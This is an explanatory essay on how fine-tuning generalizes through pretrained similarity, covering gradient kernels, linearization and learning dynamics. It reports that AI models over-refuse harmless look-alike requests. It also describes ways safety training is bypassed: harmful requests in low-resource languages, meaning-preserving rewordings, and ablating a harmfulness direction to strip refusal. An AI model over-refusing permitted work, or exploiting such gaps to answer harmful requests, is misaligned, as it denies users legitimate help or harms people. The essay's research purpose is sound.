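# How pretrained representation similarity carries fine-tuning effects to unseen inputs

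## The question and the concepts it needs

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use far fewer examples than in the first phase of training, and choose them to change how the model behaves, for instance so that it refuses harmful requests. No set of examples covers everything users will later type, so the model's behaviour depends largely on how training on some inputs changes its answers to others. According to one explanation, a training step on one input affects the model's answer to another in proportion to how similarly the model represented the two inputs before fine-tuning.

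Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, using only English chat messages as examples. A user then sends one of those requests in Yoruba. Another user sends it to the model running as an agent, with access to external tools, and the model must decide whether to fetch a web page before it answers. The training examples include neither situation, and the model might refuse in both, in one, or in neither.

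Experiments close to these two cases gave mixed results. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested six models on 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% in English and 55% in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the Yoruba requests, but native speakers judged that it had understood only 8% of them, so its low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba is poor evidence of safety.

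For the tool case, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026, *Before Retrieval Begins*) fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The data contained no tool calls. They tested whether the models would call a web-retrieval tool for 296 other harmful requests. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while harmless tool use remained almost intact. In the other four, the training also damaged harmless tool use, so a fall in harmful calls could not count as a learned refusal. This is pilot evidence, with one training run per model, but it shows that refusal can extend to a kind of output absent from the training data.

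### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model computes its output from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Olmo 3, an open family of models, comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model goes through a vast body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. For example, training on "the capital of France is Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" after "the capital of France is".

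Supervised fine-tuning keeps this objective but applies it to pairs of prompts and desired answers, such as a request for help with a burglary and a polite refusal. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired answer. The loss on the first token of the refusal is about 2.3 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

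Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. For example, a developer might mark a refusal as better than instructions for a burglary. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, whereas the older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers.

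In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from a fixed rule, such as a check on the result of a sum. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the fixed-rule variant as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The chat version of Olmo 3 went through supervised, preference-based and reinforcement training, in that order.

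Safety training can use any of these methods. By contrast, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Its developers filtered the refusals out of its fine-tuning data and then rewarded it for answering every query.

Much of the research on fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing the original ones and training a small addition to them. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains a 4,096 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4,096 matrix A, and replaces W with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). It therefore trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

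### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more text than fine-tuning. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, while all the later fine-tuning of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, less than a hundredth as much. Refusals make up only part of those 45 billion.

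Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that some failures of safety training occur because pretraining gives a model abilities in more domains than safety training covers. In the remaining domains, the model can follow a request without the restraint it shows elsewhere. They called this mismatched generalization. They distinguished it from a conflict between the aims of following instructions and refusing harmful ones, which can cause failures even in domains that safety training covers.

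They also argued that making models larger would not fix the mismatch alone, because a larger model acquires more abilities, and each new ability is another domain that safety training must cover. Their evidence came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They could not inspect the training data or inner workings of these proprietary models, and they described their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect.

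The general pattern has lasted. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (September 2026) found that changing the form of a request while keeping its meaning moved scores on three usefulness benchmarks by at most four percentage points but substantially raised the rate of safety failures. Safety coverage also varies by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 complied with 8% of requests about trafficking and 93% of requests about surveillance. Part of that gap may be deliberate, since surveillance has lawful uses and trafficking has none.

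The hypothesis leaves open which uncovered domains will fail. In the tool experiment, refusal appeared in a setting that the training data did not cover, and the two models' figures for Yoruba differed widely. Predicting such results requires a measure of how far the effects of a given piece of training extend, and the candidate measures are taken from inside the model.

### Gradients, activations and directions

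A gradient lists, for every parameter, how much a small increase in that parameter would change an output or a loss. If a model has two parameters and the gradient of its loss is (2, −1), raising the first parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. A training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient, here by (−0.02, +0.01) if the step size is 0.01. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so a step that improves its answer to one request will usually change its answers to others.

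A model processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. At each layer, the model has a vector for each token, called an activation or representation, which typically contains several thousand numbers. To find out what a model has computed about a request, researchers often read the activation at the request's last token in a layer near the middle of the stack.

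Cosine similarity compares two such vectors by the angle between them. It is their inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results) divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their inner product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Representational distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity, which is 0.04 here.

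A direction is a vector in activation space that is associated with a property of the input. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) obtained a harmfulness direction in a standard way. They averaged the activations of many harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. If the harmful average were (4, 5) and the harmless average (1, 1), the difference would be (3, 4) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of v with a new request's activation serves as a harmfulness score. A request with activation (2, 3) scores 3.6, between the harmless average at 1.4 and the harmful average at 6.4.

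A score of this kind shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the activation to test whether the model's answer depends on it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. For example, adding 2v to (2, 3) gives (3.2, 4.6) and raises the score from 3.6 to 5.6. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v, which changes (2, 3) to (−0.16, 0.12) and reduces the score to zero. When Aziz and colleagues ablated their harmfulness direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of harmful requests dropped to nearly zero, and in two other models it dropped below 15%. Refusal in those models therefore depends on something along that direction.

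### Three claims about how training spreads

The explanation by similarity contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for all.

The spread claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that training a model on some inputs changes what it does on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up around 5% of the fine-tuning examples and the resulting model gave safe answers to around 95% of harmful prompts.

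According to the similarity claim, fine-tuning changes the model's answers to unseen inputs through similarities that the model already had after pretraining. The claim would be false if fine-tuning mostly built new groupings, or if the answers changed in ways that no earlier similarity predicts.

The relevance claim concerns which features make the model's representations of two requests similar. For safety training to generalize to the right requests, the model must represent harmful requests as similar to one another across languages and formats, and harmless requests as less similar to them. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this. A model that learns to predict text could easily group requests by vocabulary and topic instead. For example, "how to kill a Python process" shares most of its words with a question about killing a snake.

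Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, involves spread and similarity without relevance. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. But the models also rejected more than 20% of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

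To find out why, they measured the similarity between the harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes using the gradient kernel, which compares the gradients of two inputs. The similarity was high before refusal training and roughly unchanged after it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that the kernel is fairly stable over training. Refusal had spread to the harmless requests through a similarity that came from pretraining and did not distinguish them from harmful ones.

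That result is a correlation, measured by an approximation on 25 requests of each type. Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. Before the refusal training, they added a stage that pushed the activations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes apart, then ran the same refusal training. On a benchmark of look-alikes not used in the added stage, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. The extra data alone does not explain this gain, because a comparison model given extra look-alikes with proper answers during the refusal training reached only 53%.

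Evidence from changing the requests instead of the model supports the same conclusion. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless requests drew fewer refusals as their wording became less similar to that of the harmful requests in the training data. However, rewording a request can change more than its similarity to those harmful requests.

The opposite failure, in which fine-tuning does not affect an input it is relevant to, is more dangerous. If a model represents a harmful request in Yoruba very differently from its English counterpart, refusal training in English may not affect the Yoruba request, and the model may answer it. The model may also comply for other reasons. Aziz and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from ten widely used languages and found that it still separated harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba and five other low-resource languages, often in cases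 where the model complied. Those models had already been fine-tuned, so the finding does not show how similar the requests were after pretraining alone. It does show that a model can extend this distinction to a new language and still fail to refuse harmful requests.

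## How a training step on one input changes the answer to another

Lu and colleagues compared requests using a gradient kernel, which is the inner product of two inputs' gradients. This inner product determines how far a small training step on one input moves the output on the other.

### The first-order result

Let f(x; θ) be a number that a model with parameters θ computes for an input x. It could be a refusal score, positive when the model refuses and negative when it complies. Suppose training moves the parameters from θ to θ + Δ. For small Δ, a Taylor expansion gives the new output on any other input x′:

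f(x′; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x′; θ) + ∇f(x′) · Δ

Here ∇f(x′) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, and the dot is an inner product. The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of Δ.

A gradient step on a training input x sets Δ = −η∇L(x), where L is the loss and η the step size. The loss depends on the parameters only through f(x), so its gradient is ∇f(x) multiplied by a single number L′, the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Putting this into the expansion gives

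change in f(x′) ≈ −η L′ × (∇f(x′) · ∇f(x))

and the inner product in brackets is the gradient kernel K(x′, x).

In the earlier example with two parameters, a step on a request with loss gradient (2, −1) moved the parameters by (−0.02, +0.01). The same step lowers the loss on a request with gradient (1, 1) by 0.01, although the model never trained on that request. It doesn't affect a request with gradient (1, 2), because the inner product of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is zero, and it raises the loss on a request with gradient (−1, 1) by 0.03. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* calls two examples orthogonal when a step on one doesn't affect the other, contradictory when it raises the other's loss, and interchangeable when they carry nearly the same information.

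### Three factors in the change of a probability

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a single score is a simplification. The model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived the corresponding result for this case. After one step on input x with correct token y, the log-probabilities on x′ change by

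Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the training signal, which in supervised fine-tuning equals the model's current probabilities on x minus the desired ones. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "refuse" and "comply", and the model refuses x with probability 0.1. If the training answer is "refuse", G is (0.1 − 1, 0.9 − 0), or (−0.9, 0.9). Because of the minus sign in the formula, the training step pushes "refuse" up and "comply" down. As the model learns the answer, G shrinks towards zero, so further steps on x have less and less effect on other inputs too.

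K determines how strongly the training signal from x affects the logits on x′. It is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, and each entry is the inner product between the gradient of one logit on x′ and the gradient of one logit on x. If all the entries are near zero, a training step on x barely changes the logits on x′.

The term A converts changes in the logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x′, because the probabilities must still sum to one. Suppose the training step raises the "refuse" logit on x′ by 0.09 and lowers the "comply" logit by the same amount. A refusal probability of 0.1 then rises to about 0.12, while a probability of 0.001 rises only to about 0.0012. The model can therefore respond differently to two inputs that are equally similar to the training example, because it was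 much less likely to refuse one of them before the step.

Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the formula on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A large step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" on images of a 9, which look similar, and hardly changed the predictions for a 0. Over a whole training run, the same pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8, kept influencing each other.

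To extend the formula to full answers, they treated the prompt and answer as one sequence and summed the contributions of all the answer's tokens. The kernel then depends on the answers as well as the prompts. This works when the training data supplies the answer, as in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their analysis did not directly cover reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends it to one such method. Lu and colleagues avoided the complications of long answers by analysing only the first token, which is a reasonable shortcut for refusals if the first word is usually enough to identify them.

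### Supervised and preference fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland tested these predictions on six small models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from a public preference dataset. For 500 of the prompts, they prepared other answers, such as paraphrases, answers to different questions and scrambled sentences. After every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to each one.

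The probability of the training answer rose throughout. The probabilities of its paraphrases, the rejected answer to the same question and even an unrelated English sentence rose slightly at first and then fell. Ren and Sutherland attribute this early rise to similarity to the training answers. The later fall occurs because G shrinks, which weakens the increase, while the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must still sum to one. Scrambled sentences became less probable from the start.

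Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely. A fine-tuned model may therefore answer one question with material it learned for another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is a cause of some hallucinations.

Some of the researchers' results indicate which texts the models treated as similar. Training on text that ChatGPT had paraphrased made other ChatGPT text more probable, largely regardless of its meaning. Paraphrases that kept the form of the training answer but changed its meaning usually ended up more probable than those that kept the meaning but changed the form. The researchers call this only a sign that form may matter more than meaning in supervised fine-tuning, but if it holds for refusals, it counts against the relevance claim.

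The match between formula and experiment is mostly qualitative. Computing the full kernel for a language model required too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland derived a lower bound on its size from the observed changes. They had expected the kernel between normal and scrambled sentences to be very small, but the bound was large late in training, with a negative effect on the scrambled text. Most of the measurements compare different answers to prompts from the training set, an easier case than a prompt in a new language or format.

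Preference fine-tuning adds a second training signal that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. In DPO, both signals weaken once the model separates the two answers well. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, nearly every tracked answer lost probability, even the preferred one. The probability moved to whichever token was already most likely at each position. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the continuation made up of these tokens rose from −113 to −63.

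They named this the squeezing effect and proved that it occurs in logistic regression, a much simpler model. The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable. To reduce it, they trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* also traces the effect to the downward push, and reports a different remedy that improved DPO on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

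Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely, even on the training prompt itself. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that this drop tends to be larger when the two answers are more similar, and that a similarity score computed from the model's internal representations identifies the training pairs most responsible for it.

### Activations and backward signals

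The kernel as described so far compares gradients, while the explanation by similarity is about representations. The way a parameter matrix enters the computation connects the two.

A matrix W in the model takes an activation a and produces Wa. Let d be the backward signal, a vector that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of Wa on the model's final output. Raising the entry of W in row k and column m by a small amount changes the kth entry of Wa in proportion to a_m, and the final output in proportion to d_k × a_m. The gradient for W is the table of all these products, known as the outer product of d and a. For a second input with activation a′ and backward signal d′, multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

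(a · a′) × (d · d′)

The first factor is the dot product of the two representations, which measures their similarity without dividing by their lengths. The second compares how a change at that point would affect the rest of the model on each input.

Similar activations don't guarantee that training on one input moves the output on another in the same direction, because the effect also depends on the backward signals. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have an inner product of 24. If both inputs have the backward signal (1, 0), this matrix contributes 24 to the kernel. If the second input's backward signal is (0, 1) instead, the matrix contributes 0. If it is (−1, 0), the matrix contributes −24, and its update moves the two outputs in opposite directions.

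A transformer applies the same matrix W at every token, so the gradient for W is a sum of outer products, one per token. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is therefore the sum of (a_i · a′_j)(d_i · d′_j) over every pair of tokens i and j, where a is the activation entering W, d is the backward signal at its output, and primes mark the second input. The full kernel adds these sums over all the trained matrices. When researchers compare two requests by the cosine similarity of their last-token activations in one middle layer, they capture a small part of this total and discard the vectors' lengths and the entire backward signal.

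Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, applied this kind of factorization to a complete language model. They separated the readout, the last matrix, which turns the final activation into logits, from the layers below it, which they call the backbone. For the readout the backward signal is simple. It is a vector g, equal to 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's current probabilities. If h is the final activation, training the readout on one token changes the log-probability of another by about

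η × (g · g′) × (h · h′)

The readout term is large mainly when the two predictions involve the same tokens. In the backbone term, g first passes back through the readout, which can give different tokens similar backward signals. If a developer trains a model to begin its refusals with "Sorry", the readout term may have little effect on a French refusal that would begin with "Désolé", because the tokens differ. The backbone term can have more effect if the readout gives the two tokens similar backward signals.

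To reduce the computation needed for the backbone term, Ren and colleagues approximated it by adding the similarity of the two inputs' activations summed over the layers to a count of shared tokens, then multiplying the total by the similarity of the backward signals. They tested whether the resulting scores could be used to match an English exam or maths question to the same question in Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, embedding similarity alone matched 12.5% of the exam questions and 8.5% of the maths questions. The readout term matched 49% and 45%, and both terms together matched 63% and 60%.

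Both scores that include the backward signals did far better than embedding similarity alone, as expected from the factorization. However, the approximation is not better than every gradient method. One older method in the same comparison found 69% of the exam questions, but only 37% of the maths ones. Finding a translated question is also easier than showing that training on one version changes the answer to the other.

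Ren and colleagues also note that the activations of any two inputs typically have a positive inner product. If so, whether training on one input helps or harms the answer to another depends mostly on the backward signals. In their example, training on maths problems with worked solutions repeatedly raises the probability of openings such as "To solve this". On multiple-choice questions, which the model should answer with a letter from A to D, the same openings compete with the four letters, which slowly lose probability.

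To test this, they taught a model to answer the multiple-choice questions in one format, then trained it on the maths problems in either the same format or a different one. The model learned the maths in both cases. It became much worse at following the instructions for the multiple-choice questions when the formats matched, but largely kept that ability when they differed. Because the maths content stayed the same, the effect must have spread through the format.

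In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the kernel to study how fine-tuning damages older abilities. They trained two vision-language models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task neither could do at all beforehand. Supervised training on bare answers reduced the smaller model's score on an object-locating test from 88.8 to 6.1, while reinforcement learning left it at 88.4. Supervised training on correct solutions that the model had written during reinforcement learning left it at 84.6, so most of the damage came from the training answers rather than the supervised method. The kernel between the training data and the older tasks was also much larger for the bare answers than for solutions with written reasoning.

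Zhang and colleagues point out that this influence is symmetric. A small step that makes answer P more probable changes the log-probability of answer Q by as much as the same step on Q would change the log-probability of P. At a given point in training, then, refusals in English and refusals in Yoruba should affect each other equally, to first order. In practice the effects can still differ, because the model may start much further from refusing in one language, and each step changes the model that the next step starts from.

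### From one step to a whole training run

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients can change along the way. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) state that the one-step result extends to the whole run if the first-order expansion stays accurate and each input's gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning often came close to meeting these conditions on the language tasks they tried, provided the prompt suited the task.

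Suppose both conditions hold, and write f₀ for the pretrained model's output. Every step then adds a multiple of some training input's gradient to the parameters. The total change is a weighted sum of those gradients, and the output on any input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. If training reaches every target exactly, the weights α solve a set of linear equations, one per training input: the sum of the kernel terms must equal the target minus the pretrained output. In matrix form, α = K⁻¹(y − f₀), where K is the table of kernel values among the training inputs, which must be invertible, and y is the list of targets. Statisticians call this solution kernel regression. A different loss function changes the weights but leaves the form of the sum as it is.

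If an input has zero similarity to every training input, all the added terms are zero and f(x) = f₀(x), so the model keeps its pretrained behaviour on that input however long training lasts. Adding more examples that also have zero similarity to it doesn't change this.

Malladi and colleagues show that Adam, the optimizer developers commonly use to train language models, behaves early in training roughly as if it used only the sign of each entry in the training gradient. If an unseen input has gradient (1, 2) and the training input has gradient (2, −1), their inner product is zero. Replacing the training gradient with its signs, (1, −1), makes the inner product −1. Adam can therefore change the answer to an input that has no similarity to the training data under the ordinary kernel, so the relevant kernel is the one that uses the signs of the training gradient.

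### A worked example

In an invented example, suppose the gradient of the refusal score has three entries, which reflect how strongly the model represents the input as harmful, as English and as a chat message. A harmful English chat message has the gradient (1, 1, 1), and a harmful tool-use task in another language has (1, 0, 0). Before fine-tuning, the refusal score is −2 for every input, so the model always complies.

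A developer trains the model until its score on harmful English chat is +2. The score has to rise by 4, and the kernel of this input with itself is 3, so its weight is 4/3 and the parameters change by (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). A harmful chat message in another language, (1, 0, 1), has a kernel of 2 with the training example, so its score rises by 8/3 to +0.67 and the model refuses. The harmful tool task has a kernel of 1, so its score rises only to −0.67 and the model carries it out. Harmless English chat, (0, 1, 1), also has a kernel of 2, so its score also ends at +0.67 and the model refuses it, which is over-refusal.

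The developer adds harmless English chat to the training data and sets its target to its current value, −2. The two equations are 3α₁ + 2α₂ = 4 and 2α₁ + 2α₂ = 0, so α₁ = 4 and α₂ = −4. The parameters change by 4 × (1, 1, 1) − 4 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 0, 0). English and the chat format no longer contribute to refusal.

| Request | Gradient (harm, English, chat) | Score after training on harmful chat only | Score after adding harmless chat |
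|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful English chat | (1, 1, 1) | +2 | +2 |
| Harmful foreign-language chat | (1, 0, 1) | +0.67 | +2 |
| Harmful foreign-language tool task | (1, 0, 0) | −0.67 | +2 |
| Harmless English chat | (0, 1, 1) | +0.67 | −2 |
| Harmful chat in a language where harm registers at 0.3 | (0.3, 0, 1) | −0.27 | −0.8 |

The harmless examples correct the over-refusal and also extend refusal to the tool task, even though the developer added no data about tools or other languages. This works because the model has a separate entry for harm that takes the same value in every setting. If pretraining had not produced that entry, the two kinds of training example would have nothing to isolate.

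The last row shows the drawback of relying on that entry alone. In a language where the harm value is only 0.3, the score rises by 1.2 to −0.8 and the model complies. The model also complies with any other harmful request whose harm value is below 0.5, including a subtle English chat message with the gradient (0.3, 1, 1). Before the developer added the harmless examples, the model refused that message with a score of +1.07, but the refusal depended on the English and the chat format.

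A value of 0.3 is still distinguishable from 0, so a harmfulness direction in this model could separate harmful from harmless requests in the weaker language even if the model still answers the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of separation for Yoruba.

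## When the linear account of fine-tuning holds and when it fails

The kernel formula for a whole training run is accurate only while the model stays close enough to its pretrained state during fine-tuning. How close it must stay depends on the task, the training method and the length of training.

### Linearization and fixed features

Malladi and colleagues call the formula's two conditions linearization (the first-order expansion stays accurate at each step) and fixed features (each input's gradient stays close to its pretrained value).

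Take a model with two parameters, a and b, whose output is a × b. At a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). If training raises both parameters to 1.1, the linear expansion around the starting point predicts an output of 1.2, and the true output is 1.21. If training raises both to 2, the same expansion predicts 3, but the true output is 4. The gradient has doubled to (2, 2), and the kernel of the input with itself has risen from 2 to 8.

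If training covered the distance from 1 to 2 in many tiny steps, linearization would hold at every step, but the features would not stay fixed. The effect of each step would still spread to other inputs in proportion to a kernel, but training would change that kernel along the way. The claim that pretrained similarities govern the spread therefore depends on fixed features as well as linearization.

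### Tests on classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words instead of writing text. All 14 tasks were classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each task, they drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned the model on each set and separately solved the kernel regression for the same set, using the pretrained model's kernel.

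Kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score on 12 of the 14 tasks. Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so Malladi and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning works like kernel regression. They put the fine-tuned parameters into the first-order expansion and checked whether this linearized model achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. They also checked whether the average relative distance between the kernels before and after fine-tuning was below 2. Eight tasks consistently passed all the checks.

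They set these thresholds by hand, and two are lenient. A kernel whose entries had nearly tripled could still count as fixed, and a linearized model could pass while missing almost half of what fine-tuning achieved. The accuracy scores are more informative. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning with Adam raised accuracy on film reviews from 79.0% to 89.3%, and the linearized model reached 88.6%. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.1% to 67.9%. The linearized model achieved only about a third of that improvement, reaching 55.1%.

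The effect of adding data varied by task. On MNLI, the gap between plain gradient descent and kernel regression grew from 6 percentage points with 16 examples per class to 8 with 64 and 11 with 512. On a task of sorting questions by type, the gap shrank from 24 points to 15 and then 9.

The wording of the task affected how closely kernel regression matched gradient descent. For film reviews, the researchers added "It was" and a blank, which the model filled with "great" or "terrible". This turned the task into the kind of word prediction that the model did in pretraining. With 16 examples per class, gradient descent then reached 89.0% and kernel regression 88.3%. Without the added words, the researchers had to attach a new classification layer, and gradient descent reached 79.7% and kernel regression 62.3%.

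Malladi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If a very wide pretrained model can already solve the task with a suitable prompt, fine-tuning needs to change little, and both conditions hold. The failures are broadly consistent with this. The prompt for question types was only a colon, and the MNLI prompt put "Maybe" between two sentences, which often produced ungrammatical text. By the same reasoning, refusal training should be closer to linear in a model that already tends to refuse when prompted well than in one that almost never refuses.

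The learning rate can also affect whether the linear account holds. On a news-topic task, kernel regression did as well as fine-tuning with Adam, yet fine-tuning failed the linearization check. The researchers suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept training linear, but that the rate with the best accuracy was larger.

For most tasks, the kernel based on gradient signs described Adam about as well as the ordinary kernel described gradient descent. But the sign-based kernel isn't symmetric, so under Adam, refusals in English and Yoruba need not affect each other equally, even to first order. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1), a step that raises the output on the second input lowers the output on the first. A step that raises the output on the first uses the signs (1, 1) and also raises the output on the second, because the inner product of (2, −1) and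 (1, 1) is +1.

Malladi and colleagues also proved that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged. In their set-up, one of LoRA's two small matrices starts at zero and the other at random values. LoRA's initial gradient is therefore a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections roughly preserve inner products. The result applies to plain gradient descent, and only where full fine-tuning already meets the two conditions.

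All this evidence comes from short runs on one small model. Apart from the sets with 512 examples per class, the training sets had at most 384 examples, whereas Lu and colleagues used 21,000 in their refusal experiments. The tests did not cover written answers or reinforcement learning. The theory for Adam covers only early training, and Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that, at least with large batches, no kernel can describe Adam in general later in training.

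### A penalty on distance from the pretrained model

A developer can also push fine-tuning towards the linear solution. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added to the loss a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the current parameters and the pretrained ones. Their bound on this distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but has a ceiling when the penalty is added. Doubling the penalty's strength halves that ceiling.

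Their main result is that the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a model that is linear throughout grows at most in proportion to training time. The rate depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters, how quickly the gradients change, and how far the pretrained outputs are from their targets. A stronger penalty reduces the part that comes from changing gradients, though each further increase helps less.

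This guarantee covers only the outputs on the training inputs, whereas the spread of safety training concerns other inputs. It also weakens as training continues, so it is of little use for long runs. The proofs assume squared loss and gradient descent, which developers rarely use for language models.

The experiments again used RoBERTa-base, with rank-8 LoRA, a more realistic loss and a variant of Adam. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured departure from linearity with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

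| Task and penalty strength | Distance from pretrained parameters | KL divergence from linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality, none | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| Grammaticality, 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| Grammaticality, 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| Film reviews, none | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| Film reviews, 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| Film reviews, 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
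| Film reviews, 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 brought both models closer to linear with almost no loss of accuracy. But on film reviews, the weakest penalty left the model slightly less linear than no penalty did, even though the parameters had moved less. Distance from the pretrained parameters is therefore only a rough guide to linearity. The remaining divergence was also substantial. For scale, the divergence between a prediction made with 95% confidence and the same prediction made with 60% confidence is 0.33.

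### Reinforcement learning on models that write text

More recently, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the linear account on language models that write long answers to reasoning problems and learn from verifiable rewards. They built a linearized version of each trained model from the starting model's gradients and the final parameters, then compared its predictions with the trained model's. They report that the linearized version was often a good approximation and that the models' internal features changed very little.

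They argue that this has a cost, because a linear model learns quickly only what its kernel already supports. They measure the fit between a kernel K and a list of target labels y by

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ × ‖y‖²)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K, and ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared labels. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless look-alike need opposite answers, +1 and −1, and each has a kernel of 1 with itself. If the kernel between them is 0, the alignment is 0.71. If it is 0.9, the alignment falls to 0.05. In the second case, a linear model trained with squared loss learns to move both answers together 19 times as fast as it learns to move them apart. Over-refusal is what one would expect if training stops before the slower lesson has taken hold.

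Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on small image classifiers, whose pretraining they could control. They made some classes much rarer than others in the pretraining data, then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the lower the alignment for the rare classes and the longer the networks took to learn them.

In language models, training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Prolonged training on hard problems extended the range of problems the models could solve but made them worse at easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably happens because the models move far from their original representations. If so, a training run can start in the linear regime and leave it when learning the data requires something the pretrained features don't provide.

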